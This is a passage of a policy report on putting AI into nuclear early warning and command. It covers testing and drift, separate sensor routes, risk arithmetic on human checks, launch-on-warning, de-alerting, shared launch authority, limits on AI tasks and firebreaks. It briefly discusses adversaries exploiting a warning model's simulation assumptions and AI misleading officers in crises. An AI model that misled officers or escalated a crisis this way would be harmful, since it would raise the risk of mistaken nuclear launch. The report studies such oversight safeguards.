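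Testers can check whether a model recognises simulated attacks, but they have no real attack against which to check the simulation. If the same simulation supplies both the training and the test data, a high score may only show that the model has learned the simulation's assumptions. An adversary who knew those assumptions could plan an attack that departed from them. Competing simulations built by independent teams would expose some disagreements, but all the teams might still share a mistaken idea of how a nuclear war would begin.

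False alarms are easier to test for because every day without a nuclear attack provides more test cases. But in the example, a program that replaced two independent sensors with one fused alarm would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million to be as convincing as the pair. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about three million independent trials with no false alarms. Years of recordings could supply many cases, but readings taken minutes apart resemble each other, so they would not all count as independent, and few would come from a crisis.

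Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A good average score could hide a weakness in the conditions that matter. The participants wanted repeated tests for false alarms, manipulation and drift, which is a decline in performance as the incoming data change. New satellites, new rockets and a busier sky could cause drift in a warning model that once passed its tests.

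### What a safer design would require

Officers would need a route for sensor data that bypasses the AI. In 1979, officers could dismiss a false attack warning because some data had reached them without going through NORAD's computer. Hardly anyone could interpret raw infrared measurements in a few minutes, so the bypass would also need to make the data readable. Simple, separate software for each sensor could display the detections with their source and time. Higgins wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails or becomes unavailable, and the same software could help with that too.

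The assessments should also come from programs with as little in common as possible. Shaw and colleagues describe a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on a warning, and Higgins suggests training them on different data. Voting can outweigh a mistake made by only one model, but three models that receive the same faulty satellite data may all report an attack. It would be safer for separate teams to build the infrared and radar assessments, using different simulations and without access to each other's results.

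Keeping the sensor assessments completely separate would lose some of AI's advantage, since two faint signals may reveal an attack only when a program combines them. A reasonable compromise is to run a fusion model alongside the separate assessments. It could draw officers' attention to a possible attack, but its output would not count as confirmation by a second sensor.

Each program should also state its uncertainty in a way that helps people avoid counting evidence twice. It could report how strongly the sensor data point to an attack and leave the political situation out, or show the two separately. When a sensor detects nothing, officers also need to know whether it could have detected the missiles. STRATCOM's instruction rates coverage "green" when a type of sensor covers at least 75% of the threat area, so up to a quarter may be uncovered even at the best rating. A lack of detections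 from that quarter would be very weak evidence against an attack.

Existing procedures may discourage such candour. Hayes notes that the instruction repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information, and calls this expectation misleading, if not delusional, because real information is usually degraded. The instruction itself states that anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Developers who took the requirement for unambiguous information literally might build a display that showed only "attack" or "no attack" and left out any uncertainty.

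Finally, a human team must be able to reject the fused picture and stop it from spreading. The rules for theatre warning offer a partial model. Crews who discover a false report must cancel it by data message and by voice, and if the system keeps producing false reports, they can disable the equipment that distributes them. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental release. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action for speed, but this removes a safeguard when a mistaken report could do the most harm.

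A team that rejects the AI's assessment also needs a rule for what happens next. If the infrared model indicates an attack, the radar shows nothing and the fusion program still gives a high probability of one, officers should not have to invent a procedure while missiles may be approaching. The rule could require them to tell the president that the results conflict, and why, if they know. They should also say when the radar could settle the matter, so that the president knows what waiting a few more minutes could reveal.

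## Calculating whether a human check lowers the risk

Adding AI to a warning system can strengthen one check and weaken another. For example, a program might raise fewer false alarms, but officers might become more likely to believe them. A promise to keep people in control is therefore not enough to show that the whole process has become safer. For this reason, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging NC3 by the annual probability of an accidental nuclear launch, which should stay below an agreed limit, such as one in ten million. They count a launch ordered by a leader as accidental if the order was based on a false warning.

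### The precedent from reactor safety

Saltini and Pan borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first told reactor operators which safety features to build, without working out how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated those probabilities with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded its research into both methods.

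With such calculations, a regulator can set the required result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The NRC gives the example of a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. A similar rule for nuclear warning would let each state choose its mix of people, software and sensors, provided the risk stayed below a set limit.

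According to the NRC (1998), its 1986 policy statement only proposed for further study a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, although Saltini and Pan write that the agency had defined this benchmark by then. NRC staff later concluded that they could not develop such a guideline without making it stricter than the safety goals it was meant to serve (NRC, 1998). Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, adds that the 1986 statement influenced regulatory decisions but was not a regulation. The precedent therefore supports using a number to guide decisions more than it supports using one as a strict limit.

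The safety rules for nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. The Department of Defense requires that a warhead without its arming signals have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding during its lifetime in normal conditions. For an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. A Department of Defense (2014) manual also requires measures to prevent inadvertent launch, but it sets no numerical limit for that risk. Neither rule seems to cover a launch the president orders because of a false warning, since the crews would be carrying out a valid order.

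### A worked example

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI program reports a threat that does not exist. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false report becomes the basis for strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan assign no numbers to these branches, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

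Suppose a country's warning system produces one serious false warning a year. Technical checks miss one in 1,000 of these warnings. When they miss one, officers endorse it one time in 100, and when officers endorse it, the leader orders a launch one time in 100.

Mistaken launches per year = 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

The table shows what happens when some of these numbers change.

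| Invented case | False warnings a year | Technical checks fail | Officers endorse | Leader orders launch | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| AI halves false warnings, but officers endorse five times as often | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 million |
| Leader always follows the officers | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Always | 1 in 100,000 |
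| No human stages | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | None | None | 1 in 1,000 |

The two human stages together cut the risk 10,000-fold. But in the second row the risk is 2.5 times as high as in the first, even though AI has halved the false warnings and the same people have the same authority. In the third row the leader still makes the decision, but the second human stage doesn't reduce the risk any further. A rule requiring a human in the loop would permit all of the first three cases.

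The multiplication is valid only if each number measures how a check performs after the earlier checks have failed. A false warning that reaches the leader has already passed the technical checks and the officers, so it is probably unusually convincing. A leader who would reject 99% of ordinary false warnings might reject far fewer of these.

One fault can also make several checks fail at once, as when two sensors share a software error. If such a fault lets one false warning in a million past the machines, the officers and the leader, the yearly risk rises to about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the starting figure, even if every other number in the first row is correct.

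### When AI lowers the risk

AI lowers the risk from a given kind of false warning if its effects on all the stages multiply to less than one:

change in false warnings × change in technical failures × change in endorsements × change in launch orders < 1

In the second row of the table, the result is 0.5 × 1 × 5 × 1 = 2.5. If AI halves the number of false warnings and otherwise affects only the officers, the risk falls only if the share of false warnings they endorse less than doubles. If AI removes nine-tenths of false warnings, the benefit disappears once that share rises tenfold. AI could also make officers better at rejecting false warnings.

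*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggested fewer false alarms as a benefit, but that would be only the first of these effects.

A full assessment would repeat the calculation for every kind of initial error and add up the results. AI might eliminate some errors and introduce others, such as a track for a missile that doesn't exist. If the total exceeded the limit, designers following Saltini and Pan's approach would remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards. Governments would also want a separate limit on missed attacks, since a system that never reported an attack would easily satisfy a limit on mistaken launches.

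Comparing a system's risk with and without AI takes less information than calculating its total risk. If AI does not affect the leader's behaviour, the leader's chance of ordering a launch is the same in both cases and cancels out. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, concludes that relative risks may be easier to explain and more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

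### Published estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree with the mistaken launch at the top. In the tree, most false alarms can lead to a launch only if they reach the conference that includes the president, or its Russian equivalent, and the leader then orders retaliation. The tree treats calm periods and crises separately, and includes the possibility that one country mistakes a terrorist's nuclear explosion for an attack by the other.

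Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 routine conferences and either zero or two of the more serious threat assessment conferences. The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If an event happens on average x times a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x). For rare events this is almost the same as x, so an average of 0.02 a year gives a chance of just under 2%.

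Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between zero and 6%, with 2% most likely, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. Because they were unsure of most inputs, they gave each a range of values. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

| Assumption | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% range |
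|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might believe one only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the second row, the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom, so the medians deserve little weight on their own. But Saltini and Pan's limit of one in ten million is 0.00001%, and even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times that. If these estimates are even roughly right, the American and Russian systems were far above the limit before anyone considered adding modern AI.

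A program could halve the risk of nuclear use and still leave it thousands of times above the limit. A government that applied the limit strictly to new systems would reject that program and keep a more dangerous arrangement. Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, which the program would meet. This goal is a more practical test for deciding whether to adopt a particular program.

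Under the model's assumptions, the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2% of the time on average. Yet crises account for about half the risk, even if leaders might also believe a false alarm outside a crisis. An AI system that worked well in ordinary conditions but misled people in a crisis could therefore increase the total risk.

Barrett and colleagues also found that reducing false alarms did not reduce the risk in proportion. Fewer harmless alarms on record provide less evidence that people reliably dismiss them, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of escalating. The model does not include the separate danger that officers would lose practice.

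Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, puts the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at around 1% a year. He writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that, at that rate, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war. His 1% estimate is close to Barrett and colleagues' median, but it covers every route to nuclear war, including deliberate escalation. Their model also relies on Hellman's estimates of how often crises occur, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

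### A proposed framework for testing AI

The American government apparently makes few such calculations. The National Academies' second volume (2024) found few official efforts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One is a STRATCOM tool that assesses the risk that deterrence will fail for each nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts update it daily, and STRATCOM's commander reports the results to the defence secretary weekly. But the tool is qualitative, and its official scope excludes both AI and inadvertent or accidental launch.

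A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a standard way to assess AI before the military adopts it. STRATCOM would write the framework with the defence research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads) and two Pentagon policy offices. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The memo calls for stricter oversight of AI in early warning and decision support than of, for example, programs that model how warheads age.

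Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents false information when given data like those it would receive in service. They would also watch operators use the system in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would then simulate attacks on the system and study how the AI and its operators reacted.

The memo sets no numerical limit and does not specify what result should keep a system out of service, but the tests with operators could replace an invented number in the worked example with a measured one. If crews handled the same planted false warnings with and without AI, testers could measure how much more often crews endorsed the warnings when they used AI. Combined with the change in false alarms, that would give a rough estimate of whether the risk had risen or fallen, covering only the steps before the leader decides. Because STRATCOM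 would be assessing systems that it wants to use, much would depend on the digital office's willingness to overrule it.

### Secret and unknown inputs

Outsiders cannot do these calculations well because, as Saltini acknowledges, governments classify most information about NC3. Barrett and colleagues used false-alarm rates that were about 30 years old, since NORAD had released no newer ones. A government could use its own secret records, but some of the necessary numbers do not exist.

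The largest gap in the evidence is the chance that a leader would act on a false warning. No leader has ever launched because of one, so Barrett and colleagues used a standard statistical formula. It starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusts for each occasion when a leader could have launched but did not. After one such occasion, like the Norwegian rocket alarm in 1995, the formula gives an average estimate of one in three that the next leader would launch. The estimate would fall to the one in 100 used in the worked example only after 98 such occasions.

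A long safe record is limited evidence that the risk is low. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war were enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 8%. Ruling out a risk above one in ten million with the same confidence would take about 30 million years without such a war.

Hellman replies that analysts can learn from partial failures. Concorde had a perfect safety record until one crashed in 2000. But by then its tyres had failed between ten and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. A tyre failure and a punctured tank were the first two steps of the 2000 accident, which killed everyone aboard. Nuclear false alarms provide similar evidence about the early branches of an event tree, but much less about the final ones, which depend on what a few people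 do in circumstances that have hardly ever occurred.

### Human failures and false comfort

Even with full access to the records, analysts would struggle to put numbers on human behaviour. Hellman points out that a reactor's cooling pump either works or fails, whereas crises differ by degree, and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak at capturing human error, organisational problems and safety culture. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) raises a similar concern about the assessments used to certify American nuclear weapon systems. Experiments do measure automation bias. In one, wrong advice misled West Point cadets one time in 12, but nobody knows how to convert that figure into a rate for warning officers.

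Multiplying several guesses can produce a reassuringly small number. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a study of industrial accidents, assumes failure rates for four layers of protection, two automatic and two human, and also arrives at one in ten million. An official who saw only the final figure could not tell whether it came from measurements or assumptions. Barrett and colleagues generally give their estimates to one significant digit to avoid implying precision, and advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

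A state could also use a low risk estimate to justify removing people. Saltini and Pan's limit would apply whether or not a human was in the loop, so a fully automatic system could formally comply if its designers calculated a small enough risk, though Saltini and Pan want to keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. Governments could go further and combine the two approaches, as other high-risk industries do. They would always require human authorisation and use calculations to decide where AI may be used before that point. Other states would find it hard to verify either part, since the calculations would depend on secret data.

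Calculation also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that democratic institutions should make this value judgement and that technical experts should only estimate the risks. They also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. Proposed limits vary widely. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied an old criterion for accidental nuclear explosions to full-scale nuclear war and calculated a limit of 0.0005% a year. This is 50 times as high as one in ten million, yet he estimated that the actual risk was at least 100 times higher than that limit.

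Saltini and Pan expect some of these difficulties. They write that states may find that they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest risk they can achieve is still unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the promise is enough. It is less helpful for deciding whether to adopt a particular AI system, because existing systems would probably fail the same test. The result would improve safety only if governments put the burden of proof on the new system and kept AI out of any role where they could not estimate its effect. A government eager to modernise might instead treat an unmeasured risk as small.

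## Decision time, shared authority and limits on where AI may be used

Even without a treaty, a nuclear-armed state can make its leader's launch decision more than a formality by giving the leader longer to decide, requiring someone else to agree, or keeping AI out of certain tasks. These changes address different failures. An extra hour may expose a false warning, but it does not restrain a leader who wants to launch anyway. A ban on AI would not prevent a false warning caused by a faulty chip, as happened in 1980.

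### Ending reliance on launch on warning

A president who will retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded does not have to decide while missiles are in flight. The time available depends instead on how long the president and the communications network would survive a real attack, which could be hours. Waiting also protects against a convincing false report, whether it comes from a sensor, an AI program or a hacker, because no warheads would arrive.

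More time may also give leaders better options. Leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, according to AI Frontiers, and many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came in the first days, before advisers had time to argue against them. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in 2026 said that slow communication between governments can also calm a crisis.

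Delaying a launch decision mainly endangers the roughly 400 American missiles in silos, most of which an attack could destroy while the president waited. Defenders of launch on warning argue that an enemy who expected a delay would be more tempted to attack. However, American submarines carry more warheads than the silo missiles do, so even an attacker who destroyed every silo would face devastating retaliation.

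A state could also retire its vulnerable missiles, which would leave it with nothing to launch hastily, as Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do so. France gave up its land-based missiles in 1996 and now relies on submarines and aircraft. The drawback is that an enemy would have fewer targets to destroy, and a technical fault in the submarine force would matter more.

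The case for waiting depends on submarines staying hidden. Lin and Shanahan both warn that an adversary might combine AI with better sensors to find them. If that happened, a state would have more reason to launch early, at a time when it was relying on AI to determine whether an attack was real.

AI Frontiers calls bans on AI launching nuclear weapons largely symbolic and favours limiting hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. But a state could reduce this danger by itself, even if its rivals kept their hypersonic weapons, by waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, because it would then depend much less on warning time.

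India's promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation is consistent with waiting out an attack before responding, and Britain and France have no silo missiles to lose by waiting. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans but to keep the ability to do it, and no president has given up the option since. In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's director was still urging nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt counterattack (Kimball, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

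A president who promised to wait for impact before launching could reverse that promise in a single phone call. The promise would be more credible if STRATCOM also rewrote its plans and exercises so that officers no longer presented a launch before impact as a standard choice.

### Taking missiles off alert

Taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting, means physically changing them so that nobody can launch them immediately. For example, crews could store the warheads separately or set a safety switch in each silo that a technician would have to reset in person. If a leader then believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the missiles could not be fired for hours or days. De-alerting also protects against impulsive and unauthorised launches.

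There are partial precedents for lengthening the time needed to launch. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and silo missiles due for retirement off constant alert. Britain says its submarines on patrol would need several days' notice to fire.

The main objection is that de-alerted forces could start a race to re-alert. Suppose two rivals each need 24 hours to make their silo missiles ready, and one starts six hours before the other. For those six hours, only the first could fire its silo missiles. Its rival would therefore want to start at the first sign of activity, even if it was only an exercise. Once both had finished, the protection would be gone. Crises account for about half the risk of inadvertent war in Barrett and colleagues' model, so a safeguard that countries reverse in a crisis would protect them much less than it seems to in peacetime.

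The danger of the race would depend on the other forces. A six-hour lead gives little advantage if the rival's submarines can retaliate throughout. That is a reason to de-alert silo missiles first and leave some submarines ready to fire. The rivals would also need a way to check each other's missiles, or each would suspect the other of a secret head start.

Congress has also repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of land-based missiles. A policy of waiting for explosions before launching would avoid that restriction, and it could hold during a crisis if the president kept to it. De-alerting would work even if the president abandoned that policy, but only until crews made the missiles ready again.

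### A second person's consent

Extra time does little good if the leader making the decision is unreliable. Kimball argues that the world is already vulnerable to "potentially irrational behavior" by the few leaders with sole launch authority. The United States screens people in other nuclear jobs for reliability, but not the president. Lin describes its Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons and their command systems and can disqualify them for emotional disorders, alcohol problems, financial trouble or misuse of computers.

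In 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him. He had no legal power to block a nuclear launch, so the precaution depended on officers choosing to call him.

A rule could make a launch order valid only if a second official, such as the vice president or defence secretary, confirmed it with a separate code. This would help most against a leader who was impulsive, drunk or confused. It would help less against a convincing false warning, because both people would probably hear the same briefing. A second official who independently rejected nine in ten mistaken orders would cut the risk from such orders tenfold, but one who simply trusted the briefing would not reduce it at all. The official would therefore need another source of information, such as a direct line to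 the officers who monitor the sensors.

The rule would also make retaliation slower and easier to prevent. Staff would have to reach two people during a missile's flight, and an enemy could block a launch by killing either of them. Deputies could stand in, but then crews would need a reliable way to know whose consent counted. Opponents also fear that a nuclear threat would deter less if two people had to agree to carry it out. Much of this criticism would be met if the rule applied only to launches before any nuclear explosion, because a president could still retaliate alone after an attack.

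It also matters which official must agree, because a president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses but not a vice president. Critics add that the constitution makes the president commander in chief, so Congress may have no power to give a subordinate a veto over military orders. Supporters can point out that two officers must already act together to launch a silo missile, although those officers only carry out the decision.

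India's political council comes closest to shared authority on paper, but it is unclear whether the other members could stop the prime minister. Russia's rules are also unclear, and the United States has not adopted a rule requiring a second person to agree to a launch.

### Congress and first use

Another proposal would give Congress control over starting a nuclear war. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), which Edward Markey and six other senators introduced in January 2025, would bar the government from spending money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

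Supporters rely on Congress's constitutional power to declare war. The findings in an amendment from Senator Markey's office (2025) state that a first nuclear strike is a major act of war and that carrying one out without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. Opponents reply that a commander in chief may respond to sudden threats and, once a war has begun, may choose which weapons to use. No court has settled the question for nuclear weapons.

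The bill could also restrict launch on warning. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a strike counts as first use if the president orders it "without confirming that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. An order based on infrared data alone would probably meet that definition. It is less clear whether missiles detected by both satellites and radar would count as a confirmed strike before they land. If not, the bill would effectively ban launch on warning, because Congress could not vote within a missile's flight time.

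Under the bill, the president could no longer credibly threaten nuclear use on short notice, a threat some allies rely on to deter a conventional invasion. A public debate in Congress might also warn an enemy that a strike was coming and tempt it to attack first. These objections are weaker when the supposed attack is a computer error, because a delay would then prevent a disaster.

The bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket lists no action after that. An earlier version, which Senator Markey's office announced in *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023), did not become law either. No nuclear-armed state is known to require its legislature's consent for first use.

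### Which tasks to keep from AI

Almost everyone in this debate would exclude AI from the launch decision. Lin calls its use there absurd. Militaries would give up little under a ban, because hardly any want AI in that role, and several governments have already promised human control. The dispute is about using AI in the warning, planning and advice that come before the decision.

Lin would weigh the risks and benefits of each use of AI. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, if companies already do something similar, and if people have time to review the result. The risk is also lower if testers can compare the output with a known right answer, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if there is a way to limit the damage when the AI fails. Planning a cruise missile's route before a war meets several of these conditions, while recommending a response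 during an attack meets very few.

This approach suits a technology with many uses, but it does not settle hard cases. Lin acknowledges that the conditions cannot be measured on a common scale. Companies have long experience with software that recognises patterns in images, and engineers could design a warning program that officers can switch off, but neither fact makes up for the consequences of a false alarm that officers have only minutes to check.

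Lin also argues that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. That depends on how the AI got its data. If everything came through NORAD's computer, it would have received data showing an attack, but with a direct feed from the satellites and radars, it could have registered that they had detected nothing. A separate route to the sensors would have mattered more in this case than whether AI assessed the warning.

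Shanahan sees no better case for the precautionary principle than AI that could influence nuclear decisions. Under this principle, a possible catastrophe justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the danger. He wants governments to study AI in every system that could influence a nuclear decision, including conventional weapons and intelligence networks, and to prohibit uses whose combined effects are too dangerous. He accepts AI in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research.

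Such a study would be enormous. Shanahan says the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. A government that waited for complete answers would adopt almost nothing, not even tools that might catch false alarms. But Shanahan's approach covers the danger that several low-risk programs might pass an error from one to another, which Lin's tests of single uses could miss.

Kimball prefers fixed prohibitions. He would let AI assist early warning if it had no physical connection to launch authority. He would ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive" targeting, in which planners create new options during a war. An auditor could apply these rules more easily than weigh risks and benefits, but the ban on selecting targets needs a clearer boundary. Long notes that machine learning already helps sort the satellite images that much American targeting depends on,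 and he thinks this may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A workable ban might permit software to identify a building but not to rank it as a target.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the opposite view on advice. He wants AI to predict how an enemy would react to different strikes and to compare nuclear options for commanders, who would treat the results as one input among several. In his example, a model estimates how China would react to an American conventional attack on a naval base, with a 68% chance of large conventional strikes, a 20% chance of no response, and a 12% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii.

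Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But that is hard to establish, because no government has a record of nuclear wars to test the 12% estimate against. A commander could not tell whether the true figure was nearer 2% or 40%. For this reason, Lin considers it inherently risky to use AI to judge intent.

The table shows where the four writers draw the line.

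| Task | Shanahan | Lin | Kimball | Peters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and technical research | Accepts warhead design, safety and research | Accepts predictive maintenance | States no objection | Does not discuss |
| Assessing a warning | Study first, prohibit if too risky | Depends on the system and on the state's nuclear forces | Only if disconnected from launch authority | Does not discuss |
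| Choosing targets before a war | Study first, prohibit if too risky | Less risky, because people have time to check | Exclude | AI must not have authority to decide |
| Comparing nuclear options in a crisis | Today's language models are too unreliable | High risk | Exclude from adaptive targeting | Use as one input |
| Ordering a launch | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

A rule against AI advice would need to define advice. Long describes a gradual path that begins with putting the president's printed book of options on a tablet. Designers could then add links to databases, information the president had not asked for, and finally recommended actions. A government could limit the software to finding prepared options, without letting it rank them or write new ones. Under that limit, the president would decide somewhat more slowly and might miss a useful suggestion.

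The United States would probably give up little by adopting such limits now. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Limits would be harder to introduce once officers depended on the tools. No nuclear-armed state has published a list of the tasks from which it excludes AI.

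### Firebreaks

A firebreak is a barrier designed to stop an automated process from escalating a crisis to the nuclear level. The simplest kind is physical separation, which Kimball proposes. A warning program could show officers its assessment but would have no data link to the equipment that prepares or sends launch orders. A software error could still mislead the officers, but it could not trigger a launch directly.

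Other firebreaks would separate conventional war from nuclear war. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, attacking them may lead the enemy to think a nuclear attack is about to begin. To prevent this, a state could require a senior officer to approve any attack on satellites, warning radars or command links that might have a nuclear role. It could also bar its systems from automatically raising the nuclear alert level after a cyberattack or the loss of a sensor.

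The danger extends beyond satellites. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, although Indian officers denied striking a suspected nuclear storage site. An AI that selected targets only for their conventional value could make such an attack without accounting for the nuclear risk.

These barriers would slow conventional operations, and they conflict with the Pentagon's plans to connect conventional and nuclear command systems more closely. They also require a state to know which of its enemy's satellites and cables carry nuclear orders, and it may not know because the enemy keeps this secret. An automatic barrier could also malfunction and block a valid presidential order, which would undermine the deterrent.

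Barriers can also be administrative. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that no AI tool should move from a supporting task to a more sensitive one without new tests, review and approval. Otherwise, a program that analysts use to sort images of missile launchers might gradually become a standard part of attack assessment without anyone deciding that it should.

Most of this is still at the design stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of specific measures. The partners plan to test their proposals in tabletop exercises on the American system first, then ask experts whether the proposals would suit other countries. No state has announced that it uses automated firebreaks of this kind.

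### Keeping older software for critical functions

A state could also keep rule-based software for the most critical functions, such as combining sensor alerts and checking launch codes. Engineers can, at least in principle, trace a rule-based program from input to output and find the instruction that caused an error. Lin explains that the knowledge in an advanced machine-learning system is spread across a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. After a false alarm, engineers might be able to correct the exact fault in a rule-based program, but they could only retrain and retest a machine-learning system.

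Older software also fails, as the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 showed. Rule-based programs may miss faint signals that a machine-learning model would find, and old equipment becomes expensive to maintain. AI could reasonably flag possible errors while rule-based software handles the codes and orders. Much of the American system still runs on older software, mainly because modernisation is slow, and no public rule requires the military to keep it.

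### Fail-safe reviews and audits

Leaders can change these arrangements sensibly only if someone has looked for their weak points. A fail-safe review examines a state's whole nuclear system for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" to at least 1958, when the US Air Force used it for a procedure that let bombers take off on alert but not continue to their targets without a specific order.

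The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. The first, led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, ended in 1992 and produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). Most of its findings remain secret. Its clearest result was that the navy added coded locks to the missile submarines, which prevent a crew from launching on its own authority. The navy completed this work in 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

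The same review considered devices that would let the United States destroy missiles it had launched by mistake. Nobody can now stop the missiles after launch, so the devices would give people one more chance to correct an error. But an enemy who obtained the destruct codes could disable a real retaliation. Little is public about what the review recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The review includes nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that assess attacks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The reviewers finished in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that Congress has been briefed. The organisation's statement is probably more reliable,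 because it worked with Congress to secure the review and Berghofer was only assuming. The findings are not public, so it is unknown what the review concluded about AI, if anything. Berghofer found no statement from the Trump administration about carrying out the findings.

France and Britain have related arrangements. France separates the people responsible for the security of its weapons from those who would use them, and reports to parliament on these controls. Britain has a group that monitors weaknesses in its deterrent, but the government discloses very little about the group's work. Seventy-five former ministers, officers and other senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states in February 2026 to strengthen their safeguards, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Group Statement* (2026). A state can review its safeguards without a rival's agreement, and without revealing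 secrets if it keeps the results to itself. But secrecy makes it easy for a government to ignore the recommendations.

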